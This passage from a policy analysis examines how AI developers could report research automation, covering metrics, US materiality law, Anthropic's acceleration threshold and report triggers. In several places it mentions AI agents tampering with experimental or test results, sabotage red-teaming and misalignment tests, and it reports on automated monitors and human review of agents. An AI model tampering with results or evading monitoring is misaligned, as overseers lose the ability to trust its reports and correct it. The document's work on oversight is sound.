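|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Research tests | AI scores on tasks such as replicating a machine learning paper |
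| | Team comparisons | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks |
| | Oversight red-teaming | Share of sabotage attempts caught when an AI has instructions to make them |
| | Misalignment tests | How readily models deceive, sabotage or exploit flaws in scoring |
| | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score |
| Survey | Staff-reported speed-up | Researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them, by type of task |
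| | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run |
| Operational | Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity, including reviewing AI output |
| | Defects | Share of AI-generated code and analyses with errors, by level of review |
| | Subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI attempts to subvert real research |
| Organisational | Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers |
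| | Compute distribution | How computing power divides among research activities |
| | Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending |
| | Permission lists | Actions AI may take, and the human approval each one needs |

The list leaves out the share of work that AI does, which is the figure that has attracted the most attention. Anthropic has published this share both for code and for research as a whole.

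### The share of work that AI does

The code figure is easy to produce because a company's code repository already logs every change. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a share of more than 80% for code merged in May, up from the low single digits before it launched its coding agent in February 2025. In the same release, Anthropic reported that output per engineer was about eight times its earlier level.

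These two figures are not enough to work out how much code engineers still write themselves. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all handwritten, and now merges 800, of which Claude writes "more than 80%". If Claude's share is just over 80%, the engineer writes almost 160 lines, which is more than before. If it is 95%, the engineer writes only 40.

A reporting rule would have to name the base period. Anthropic compares current output with 2024 in one passage and with 2021–2025 in another. The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated the 2024 comparison. By Anthropic's account, output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so a baseline that included 2025 would give a multiple lower than eight. The rule would also need a way to attribute code that both a person and an AI have edited. Chan and colleagues point to a labelling standard proposed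 by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools.

In September Anthropic moved to a broader measure that covers research as well as code. It borrowed a scale from _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The paper divides the work of a frontier developer into six categories and more than 60 tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rates how far current AI automates each task.

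| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal help, such as looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Meaningful help with parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
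| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

Level 4 is AI-led work. In *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5. In one example of level 4, a data pipeline fails overnight and an engineer gives Claude the error report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes up what happened.

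News coverage led with the 26%, as in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic cautioned that the boundary between collaborating and leading is subjective, and that comparisons between companies would need a common method and outside verification. According to the published figures, more than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above and 26% is at level 4, so at least 64% is at level 3, just below that boundary. If raters moved a tenth of that level 3 work up one level, the AI-led share would rise from 26% to about 32% with no change in the work itself.

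Epoch AI's wording allows such a move, because a person may still correct the AI at level 4. OpenAI found that, on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of its agents' successes involved at least one human intervention. A definition that allows one correction could therefore give a very different result from one that allows none.

The definition also needs a unit. Suppose AI leads nine tasks that would each take a person an hour, and a person leads one that takes 31 hours. AI has led 90% of the tasks but only 22.5% of the work in hours. Hours are better for a report about research capacity, though someone has to estimate how long a person would have taken.

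Unless a rule defines the metrics, developers can start from the same source and still publish figures that nobody can compare. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both used Epoch AI's work within two weeks of each other. OpenAI used Epoch's categories to sort its agents' tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Anthropic used Epoch's levels to rate how far AI had taken over the research. A token count measures AI activity, including activity that fails, but not the share of the research that AI did.

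### Why a large share can mean a small speed-up

Amdahl's law limits how much a research team can gain from automating coding alone. Suppose coding takes 40% of the team's time, and AI cuts coding time by 80%. Coding then goes five times as fast, but the team's overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − 0.4) + 0.4/5), or about 1.47. Even if coding took no time, the team would go only about 1.67 times as fast. To double its overall speed, the team would need the fivefold speed-up on work that originally took 62.5% of its time.

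The word "original" is easy to overlook when a developer collects data after automation has begun. In the example, a project that once took 100 hours, including 40 of coding, now takes 68, including 8 of coding. A time survey taken today would put coding at about 12% of the work. Entering 12% in the formula would give a speed-up of about 1.1 instead of 1.47.

A share based on lines of code can mislead in the other direction. A Redwood Research commentary offers a guess that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader of Redwood's blog objected more broadly that measures of the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignore how having AI changes what work a company does. Anthropic reports that Claude once made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors, a job that the supervising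 engineer thought would have taken a person four years. If nobody would have done that job otherwise, it increases AI's share of the work without shortening any existing project by four years.

Informed people also disagree widely about how much a given staff speed-up accelerates AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would require a boost roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research took this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, but its own guess was about five times. If a developer's staff worked five times as fast, its progress would double by Redwood's guess but fall far short of doubling by Redwood's reading of Anthropic's estimate. A reporting rule should therefore ask for the staff speed-up and the acceleration factor separately, along with the method used to convert one into the other.

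### Asking staff how much faster they are

Staff surveys are the easiest way to get a speed-up figure. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how much faster AI makes them at each kind of task and how many hours a week it saves, then comparing the answers across teams. If the teams that train new models report much larger gains than the safety teams, the developer may be building capabilities faster than it can make them safe. In an earlier survey of this kind at Anthropic, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive.

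People can badly misjudge such gains. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, which METR published in July 2025, reports a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

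That slowdown was measured with AI tools that are now outdated. The programmers mostly used an editor with models from early 2025, long before agents could complete a day's work by themselves. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the original study were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster, though both margins of error included zero. METR thought these estimates were probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It decided to redesign the experiment.

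The gap between the programmers' impressions and the measured times is still relevant, because surveys depend on the same kind of judgement. The later trial also revealed a practical problem with using experiments instead of surveys. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, so the comparison group shrinks and becomes less typical.

Surveys may also miss tasks that AI has taken over completely because, as Chan and colleagues note, researchers may stop thinking of those tasks as part of their job. More automation could then lead a developer to report a falling speed-up. Survey results are still worth collecting, but a report should present them as staff opinion, with the exact questions, the number of respondents and the spread of their answers. In a small poll, it also matters how missing responses are handled. METR found that Anthropic had counted one as a negative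 answer.

### Measuring the pace directly

Compute efficiency can be measured from the models themselves, without asking the people who build them. If a developer needs half as much computing this year as last year to reach the same test score, efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues rate the cost of measuring it as moderate, since a careful estimate may require training extra models that the company will never sell, although a rough one can use existing runs. The metric's weakness is that models could need less computing to reach a given score while the best achievable score stays the same. Efficiency gains can also come from causes such as better training data or larger training runs, so they do not prove that AI did more of the research.

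An outside group can estimate some of this without access to the developer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many tests on a common scale, so that a model's position does not depend on one test that may soon become too easy. The method estimates efficiency gains and can detect rapid accelerations in progress. But it relies on public results, so it would detect an acceleration inside a company only after the resulting models had been publicly tested.

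The acceleration factor depends heavily on what the developer measures and which periods it compares. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own capabilities index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, a factor of 1.9. On METR's measure, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, a factor of 1.4. Anthropic, also using task length, says that the doubling time fell from about seven months to four, which implies a factor of about 1.75.

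These three estimates cover the whole industry, and they all show progress speeding up. But if a rule applied at a factor of 1.5, a developer could land above or below that threshold by choosing a different index. The rule should name the index and both periods. It should also fix the earlier period permanently, because a developer that always compared this year with last year would report a factor of 1 during steady but very fast progress. For example, if Anthropic maintained the doubled pace that AP reported in November for another year, a comparison with the previous year would show no acceleration.

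### Time, computing power, money and permissions

Developers can also report how they use their resources. These records seldom measure automation itself, but they are less easily biased by opinion than survey answers are.

Chan and colleagues propose measuring researchers' time with software that classifies what is on their screens and totals the hours they spend on activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. A shift from writing towards directing and reviewing would be good evidence of automation, and the hours of review also show how much oversight there is. The software would have to be built, and employees may reasonably object to it. It also misses thinking done away from the screen and can't distinguish a careful review from a page left open. A drafter could make the measurement less intrusive by asking for only team-level totals from a few weeks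 a year.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday instead measures how long agents run, in units of eight hours. Four agents running in parallel for eight hours add four agent-workdays, even if none produces anything useful. The figure is easy to collect from logs and shows how heavily researchers use agents. OpenAI warns that such indicators are hard to interpret because their relationship to research progress is uncertain. It also counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as researchers.

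Computing power may be the most informative of these resources. If a developer uses more of it to run its own models internally and less to train new ones, AI is probably doing more of the research. The developer must classify its computing by purpose, which takes some effort to set up, and small differences in the categories can change the result substantially. 吕 reports that in a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research computing to safety, or about 12% if only AI-driven research is counted. Both numbers are correct, so a developer could publish only the one that looks better. A rule should require developers to calculate the percentage from the same total every time, and preferably to report the amounts as well.

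Capital share is even easier to report, because the finance department already has the data. A developer that spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on research staff has a capital share of 80%. If the price of computing then falls by a quarter, the same computing costs $6 billion and the share drops to 75%, even though AI does as much work as before. A large training run or a round of pay rises would also move the figure. Capital share is therefore a useful supplement over several years but a poor quarterly signal.

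A permission list describes rules instead of quantities. It states, for example, whether an AI agent may merge code or start a large training run, and whether a person must approve first. Chan and colleagues consider it one of the easiest ways for a company to begin tracking oversight. The company has to choose the actions, collect the rules from each team and keep the list up to date. The list's main weakness is that it doesn't show what happens in practice. Agents may rarely use a power they have, or a person may approve every request without reading it. Even so, a regulator can understand immediately what it means when an action no longer needs approval, which isn't true of a two-point rise in an automation percentage.

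Anthropic's September figures show how operating data can complement such a list. 吕 reports that about 30,000 agents worked on research and engineering in August and made more than a billion decisions, of which automatic monitoring blocked about 0.002%, or at least 20,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 conversations a week, about 50 of which reached a human reviewer after filtering. An outsider cannot judge from these numbers whether 50 is enough, but if the number of agents doubled and the number of human reviews stayed at 50, a regulator could ask why.

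### Common definitions and who should own them

Accounting is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to define metrics quickly. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which took over the writing of US standards in 1973, was the third private body to do the job. In 2002 it began a joint project with its international counterpart to replace a patchwork of industry rules on when a sale counts as revenue. They issued the new standard in 2014, and large US companies began to apply it in 2018. The change took 16 years even though companies had been reporting revenue for generations. By comparison, Anthropic's AI-led share rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months.

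Oil and gas reserves are a closer parallel than revenue, because they are physical quantities that engineers have to estimate. The SEC adopted a definition of "proved reserves" in 1978, which let investors compare oil companies, but the definition became outdated. It valued reserves at the price on a single day at the end of the year, so a brief fall in the oil price could disqualify reserves that were still in the ground. It also excluded oil sands and gave little credit to newer surveying methods. The SEC did not modernise the definition until the end of 2008. Thirty years is too long to wait in any industry, and an AI definition could become obsolete within a year.

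The case for letting each company choose its own definitions is that developers organise research differently, and managers know which figures they use to run the business. Since the late 1990s, US accounting rules have required large companies to report results for the divisions their own managers use, rather than by standard industry. A company can also publish its own metric within weeks, whereas a regulator may need years to agree on one.

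When companies choose their own definitions, outsiders can't track change or compare developers without trusting each company's choice of yardstick, which defeats the main purpose of a reporting duty. It would be better to require a small, fixed set of metrics and let companies add others. The required set could consist of the share of work led by AI, measured in human hours; the share of AI-written code that a person reviewed; the distribution of computing power; changes to the permission list; and the acceleration factor with its margin of error. These cover the extent of automation, its effect on the pace of research, and the state of oversight. None of them needs sixteen years of preparation, since a regulator could issue a rough first version, give it a version number, and revise it every year.

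Someone has to be responsible for those definitions, with the authority to settle disputes and enough independence to rule against the companies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board learned this in the 1990s, when it proposed that companies deduct the cost of employee stock options from their profits. Technology companies lobbied hard against the change, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution opposing it. The board backed down and let companies report the cost in a footnote instead. It made the deduction compulsory only in 2004, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had weakened the opposition. By then Congress had also replaced the voluntary contributions the board relied on with a compulsory fee on listed companies.

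Epoch AI has written the most widely used draft of an automation scale, and it invites corrections from researchers. But it cannot make developers use the scale in a particular way, and Google DeepMind paid for its work on combining benchmarks. Such funding is normal for research, but an organization that sets reporting standards for developers should not depend on it. New York's new office can make rules, so it is better suited to define the metrics, provided it can hire people who understand AI research. It could start from Epoch AI's scale and settle what the scale leaves open, such as the number of corrections allowed at level 4.

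### Retiring metrics that no longer distinguish anything

AI tests quickly become too easy to measure progress. Anthropic notes that models went from low single digits to near-perfect scores in two years on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published research, they went from about 20% to near-perfect in fifteen months. METR could only say that Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to test. A statute that named any of these tests in early 2024 would probably have been out of date before the first full set of reports.

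Shares of work also saturate. Once AI writes 98% of a developer's code, that figure can barely rise. Reporting the share that people write helps for a while, because a move from 98% to 99% halves that share from 2% to 1%. When that stops being useful too, the regulator should track work that people still lead. At Anthropic, the share of work at level 3 or above has already passed 90%, so the share at level 4 is more informative, and the share at level 5 may be the next to watch.

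The statute should therefore state each metric's purpose and leave the tests and formulas to the body that owns the definitions. That body could retire a metric when, for example, every developer has scored above 95% for two consecutive quarters, or when the differences between quarters are smaller than the measurement error. It should keep that decision, because a company that could retire its own metrics would be tempted to do so when they became embarrassing. Developers should report the old metric and its replacement together for at least two quarters so readers can connect the two series.

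### The example developer

The example developer, a fictional AI company, reported an AI-led share of 20% last quarter and 30% this quarter, but it changed its definition in between. The old definition counted a task as AI-led only if nobody corrected the AI before the final check, and the new one allows one correction. Under the old definition, this quarter's share would be 23%, so only three points of the ten-point rise reflect a change in the work. The other seven come from the new definition.

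The company also estimates its acceleration factor at 1.8, with a 95% interval of 1.35 to 2.4. Its safety framework sets a factor of 2 as a threshold for further precautions. The estimate is below that threshold, but the interval extends well above it. The interval looks lopsided because the factor is a ratio, and 1.8 is a third larger than 1.35, just as 2.4 is a third larger than 1.8.

An AI-led share of 30% is compatible with an acceleration factor of 1.8. If AI took over 30% of the original work and did it instantly, while everything else stayed the same, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.43. But AI also helps with the work that people still lead, and the company may have bought more computing power since the earlier period.

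## Setting what triggers a report

The law's definition of the trigger determines whether the example developer must tell anyone that its acceleration factor may exceed the threshold. A standard requires companies to report whatever is material and leaves them to judge what counts. A fixed rule lists the items to report and sets the timing, such as every quarter or within days of a defined event.

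US securities law combines the two, with a fixed rule for quarterly accounts and a standard for risk factors.

### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the work each approach requires. Lawmakers decide most of a rule's content in advance, whereas companies, regulators and courts have to work out what a standard means each time they apply it. A detailed rule is therefore most worthwhile when the same question comes up often. Five frontier developers reporting every quarter would file only 20 reports a year, so this argument only weakly supports a long list of requirements. But a standard would make it harder for officials to compare developers.

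Some specialists doubt that any fixed rule can capture the risk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of a runaway acceleration. This objection is stronger against a rule that halts development than against one that requires a report. If a reporting rule requires the wrong figure, the developer wastes some effort and officials can ask for a better one.

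Bodkin and colleagues also note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values at which its published automation metrics would trigger limits. They propose an audit rather than a percentage threshold. An independent auditor picks a piece of research and asks the staff responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. A reporting rule could require the developer to report a failed audit within days.

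A detailed rule also needs secure legal authority. In March 2024 the SEC adopted detailed climate disclosure rules. On 29 May 2026 it proposed to withdraw all of them, and Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that they had never taken effect. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, the SEC now considers them an overreach, and withdrawal would return companies to their existing, principles-based obligations. A legislature that wants automation metrics every quarter should put that duty in the statute. If New York's new office relied only on its general rulemaking power, a developer could challenge its authority, or a later head of the office could reverse the policy.

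### How US law defines materiality

The leading definition of a material fact comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and proposed to acquire the rest. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document shareholders received before voting left out facts about National's control of the company. The lower court had treated a fact as material if a shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this test would lead nervous companies to bury shareholders in trivia. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important, because the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information.

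One omitted fact was that National's president chaired TSC's board. Shareholders already knew that National's nominees held half the board seats, so the Court refused to rule that the omission was obviously material. The same fact can therefore be material at one company and not at another. If the public already knows that AI leads 30% of a developer's research, a count of the tokens its agents processed probably adds little, but news that agents are now allowed to start the largest training runs without human approval would add a great deal.

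*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that might never happen. Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was, and shareholders who sold before the merger announcement sued. Basic argued that talks are not material until the two sides agree on the price and structure of the deal. The Court conceded that this rule would be easy to apply but rejected it. Companies must instead weigh the probability of an event against its magnitude. A merger matters so much to a small company that even a fairly unlikely one can be material.

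By that reasoning, a developer could not treat crossing a safety threshold as immaterial just because its chief executive had not yet formally confirmed it. If crossing the threshold would restrict the company's training runs, investors would probably want to know about a one-in-four chance of it. But *Basic* gives no formula for combining probability and magnitude, so two careful lawyers could disagree about whether a one-in-ten chance is material. An AI law that adopted this test would still need to create a duty to disclose.

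Accountants had developed a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% was immaterial. The SEC's staff rejected it as a safe harbour in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999). Companies may start with a percentage, but they must also consider the context. A small error can be material if it hides a change in trend, turns a loss into a profit, affects compliance with a regulation or raises managers' pay. The bulletin covers financial statements and is staff guidance, not law, but the same reasoning applies to thresholds for AI metrics. If a developer reported an acceleration factor of 1.95 when its data gave 2.04, the error would be only about 4%, but it would conceal that the estimate had passed a threshold of 2.

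The bulletin also distinguishes between amounts that a company can measure precisely and those it can only estimate. Correcting last quarter's factor from 1.80 to 1.78 would be of almost no use to readers when the interval runs from 1.35 to 2.4. The company can count from its records how many AI-written changes a person reviewed, so it has less excuse for getting that number wrong.

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a company's argument that reports of harm from its product could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales. Doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. The Court reasoned that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, and a reasonable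 investor might too. It added that the mere existence of such reports does not make them material, and that their source, content and context matter.

AI developers will often have evidence of this kind. Three cases in which an agent tampered with experimental results would not establish how often agents tamper, but an official would still want to hear about them. A developer also could not defend its silence by arguing that its acceleration factor was not significantly above 2 at the 95% level, because a developer whose evidence falls short of that level could still be fairly sure it had passed the threshold.

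The Supreme Court ruled on Basic's 1977 and 1978 denials ten years after the company issued them, and the other two cases each took about seven years from the disputed disclosures. A court can still compensate shareholders after that long, but an official deciding whether to inspect a developer needs the figures within weeks. A materiality standard is therefore a poor way to obtain a number the drafter already knows officials will need.

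### Material to whom?

The reasonable investor in these cases cares about share value. The EU adopted a wider test, called double materiality, in its 2022 Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. A company reports a matter if it affects the company's finances or if the company's activities significantly affect people or the environment. For possible future harms, the company considers both severity and likelihood, and severity takes precedence where human rights are at stake. A developer applying this test could not leave out a loss of oversight merely because it was unlikely to move the share price.

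The directive would originally have covered about 50,000 companies, many of which objected to the cost. In December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The change, which became law in early 2026, kept double materiality. Cost is a weaker objection to a law that covers a handful of very rich developers. But a drafter should not copy the employee threshold, because a company that automates its research may need fewer employees.

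Double materiality also leaves the company to decide which effects on the public are significant. A drafter could make that judgement easier to check by keeping the *TSC* test but replacing the reasonable investor with a reasonable public safety official. A fact would be material if there were a substantial likelihood that such an official would consider it important in deciding whether to inspect a developer or order precautions. The developer would then have to consider a specific decision rather than the interests of society in general.

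### When companies judge materiality themselves

Since December 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to report a material cyber incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the incident. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", but the rule sets no number of days for making it.

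Paul Hastings, a law firm, reviewed about 75 disclosures by about 50 companies in roughly the first year. Of these, 78% came within eight days of discovery, so most of the companies that reported did not use the open-ended start to delay. Fewer than 10% described the incident's material impact, which is the information the rule was meant to produce. The review could not include incidents that companies judged immaterial and never disclosed, so the total is weak evidence of how honestly companies apply the test.

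UnitedHealth's report on one of the largest attacks in the period was fast but uninformative. In February 2024, hackers disabled Change Healthcare, a subsidiary that processes payments for much of the US health system. UnitedHealth filed a report within about two days, stating that it had not determined that the attack was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. The attack cost the company about $3 billion that year, and the hackers obtained data on roughly 190 million people.

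Other companies reported incidents under Item 1.05 that they did not consider material. Microsoft used it in January 2024 to disclose that hackers had read some executives' emails, and wrote that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations. In May, Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to reserve Item 1.05 for incidents they had found to be material. They could report other incidents under Item 8.01, which is optional. Many companies then switched to Item 8.01, which has no deadline or required contents.

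On 22 May 2025, five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) describes complaints that the rule is ambiguous and its deadlines too tight. The rule apparently still applied in December 2026.

The companies that reported mostly did so quickly, so the rule's main weakness was in what it required them to disclose. A drafter could require the first report on an AI incident to include specific facts, such as what the agent did, which systems it reached and whether a person has stopped it. The developer could mark the consequences as undetermined and add its assessment later. The deadline should run from the discovery of the incident, so that the developer cannot postpone the report by continuing to deliberate.

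### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Voluntary safety frameworks also leave the developer to decide when a threshold applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, provides two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has several conditions:

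- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- The pace is also at least twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such contributions, over three or more generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
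- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

The policy measures the rate of progress by how many years of normal progress a developer makes in one year. If computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, together they produce a ninefold gain. Two normal years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a developer must achieve that gain in one year to double its rate. An 18-fold gain is only about 1.3 times the normal rate, even though 18 is twice 9.

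Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown, because the trend might continue at the same pace. Suppose a developer's models once gained 10 points a year on some index, but easy improvements have run out and they would now gain only five without AI. If AI brings the gain back to 10, it has doubled the expected rate, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

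The threshold applies only "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. They then share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means.

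Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the company has found that a model covered by the report crosses the threshold and the public version has significant redactions. Whether the review is required therefore depends partly on the company's own finding, although the trust can request one at any time.

The policy has reporting deadlines, but they share a weakness with the cyber rule. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already discussed. The policy sets no deadline for announcing that the overall pace of Anthropic's research has met the threshold. The public learned of that finding in November from the share-offering document, which a company not selling shares would not have filed.

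Informed readers disagreed about when Anthropic met the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on 6 November that the company had already crossed it, because progress over the past year had been about twice as fast as in the year before and automation was probably most of the reason. Anthropic's own determination, based on expected future models, followed four days later. Zinner explains that expectations are useful here because, by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. But relying on expectations also gives the company more freedom to choose the date.

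Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to take precautions if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. That may be sensible risk management, but it would make a threshold unreliable as a legal trigger. Anthropic, however, still listed the July version as current on 2 December, so it had not rewritten the threshold after meeting it. If a statute borrowed a developer's threshold, it should fix the wording as of a given date and require the developer to keep reporting against that wording after any change.

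### Three triggers for the example developer

The example developer can find the probability that its true acceleration factor exceeds 2 by using a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, where its 95% interval is symmetrical. The natural logarithms of the lower bound (1.35), the estimate (1.8) and the upper bound (2.4) are about 0.300, 0.588 and 0.875.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so one standard error is

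(0.875 − 0.300) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.147.

The logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, which is (0.693 − 0.588) / 0.147, or about 0.72, standard errors above the estimate. A normally distributed quantity has about a 24% chance of being at least that far above its centre.

The calculation assumes the interval fully describes what the company knows. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the company may have chosen a poor index or the wrong earlier period. The interval's size is realistic, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.

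A law could require a report when the point estimate exceeds 2, when the probability that the true factor exceeds 2 reaches a set level, or every quarter regardless of the estimate. The table uses 20% for that level and a constant standard error. Its last two columns show the chance that each trigger would produce a report in a given quarter if the true factor were 2.1 or 1.6.

| Trigger | Report at an estimate of 1.8? | Chance of a report if the true factor is 2.1 | Chance of a report if the true factor is 1.6 |
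|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate above 2 | No | 63% | 6% |
| At least a 20% probability of exceeding 2 | Yes | 88% | 25% |
| Every quarter | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The point estimate is simple to check, but it is a demanding trigger because it requires a 50% probability that the developer has crossed the threshold. A developer with a 45% probability would not report. A developer whose true factor was 2.1 would miss the trigger more than a third of the time through measurement error alone. Developers would also have a reason to produce estimates just below 2.

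With the 20% trigger, the developer would report once its estimate reached about 1.77. The trigger would catch more real crossings but also produce more reports from developers that had not crossed. Those extra reports are acceptable if a report leads only to questions from an official. If a report automatically stopped a training run, the drafter might want a higher probability.

The choice of 20% is a judgement about how much a missed crossing matters compared with an unnecessary report. Raising it to 25% would be enough to exempt the example developer, whose probability is 24%. The developer's method for calculating the interval matters just as much. If the developer claimed an interval half as wide on the logarithmic scale, from 1.56 to 2.08, the probability would fall to about 8% with no change in the estimate. The body that owns the definitions should therefore prescribe how developers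 calculate both the factor and the interval.

Quarterly reporting avoids most of these problems because the developer never has to decide whether it has crossed a line. Officials would also see the factor approaching the threshold. If it rose from 1.4 to 1.6 to 1.8 over three quarters, they would have time to prepare, whereas under the point-estimate trigger they would receive no reports of the rise. Quarterly reporting adds little work if the developer already calculates the factor for its own safety framework.

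The drafter should require quarterly reports as the baseline and use the probability trigger for a faster report between quarters. If the probability is 20% or more, the developer could have 15 days from the date of the estimate to send officials the figure, the interval and the data behind them. The law should also require at least one estimate each quarter, because otherwise a developer could avoid the faster report by not calculating the factor.

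A materiality clause would still be useful for events nobody thought to list. The example developer might discover mid-quarter that an agent had altered the test results behind its estimate of 1.8. It should have to tell officials then, even though no rule mentioned that event and the correct factor was still unknown.

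## Writing rules against selective presentation

The example developer could submit every report on time and still mislead officials through its choice of wording, baseline or definition. Securities law addresses this mainly by prohibiting half-truths. That prohibition does not stop a company from staying silent, so a reporting duty also needs a list of items that every developer must report.

### Silence and half-truths

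Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company's silence on a subject violates this provision only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

Macquarie's subsidiary ran storage terminals for liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency decided to cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

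SEC rules require companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken this requirement and that the breach alone could support a claim under Rule 10b-5. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the second argument, holding that an investor has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

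After the decision, the SEC can still act against a company that leaves out a required item. The Securities Act also makes a company liable if its registration statement omits a material fact that the law required it to state. Both remedies apply only when disclosure is required, and no SEC rule specifically requires research automation metrics.

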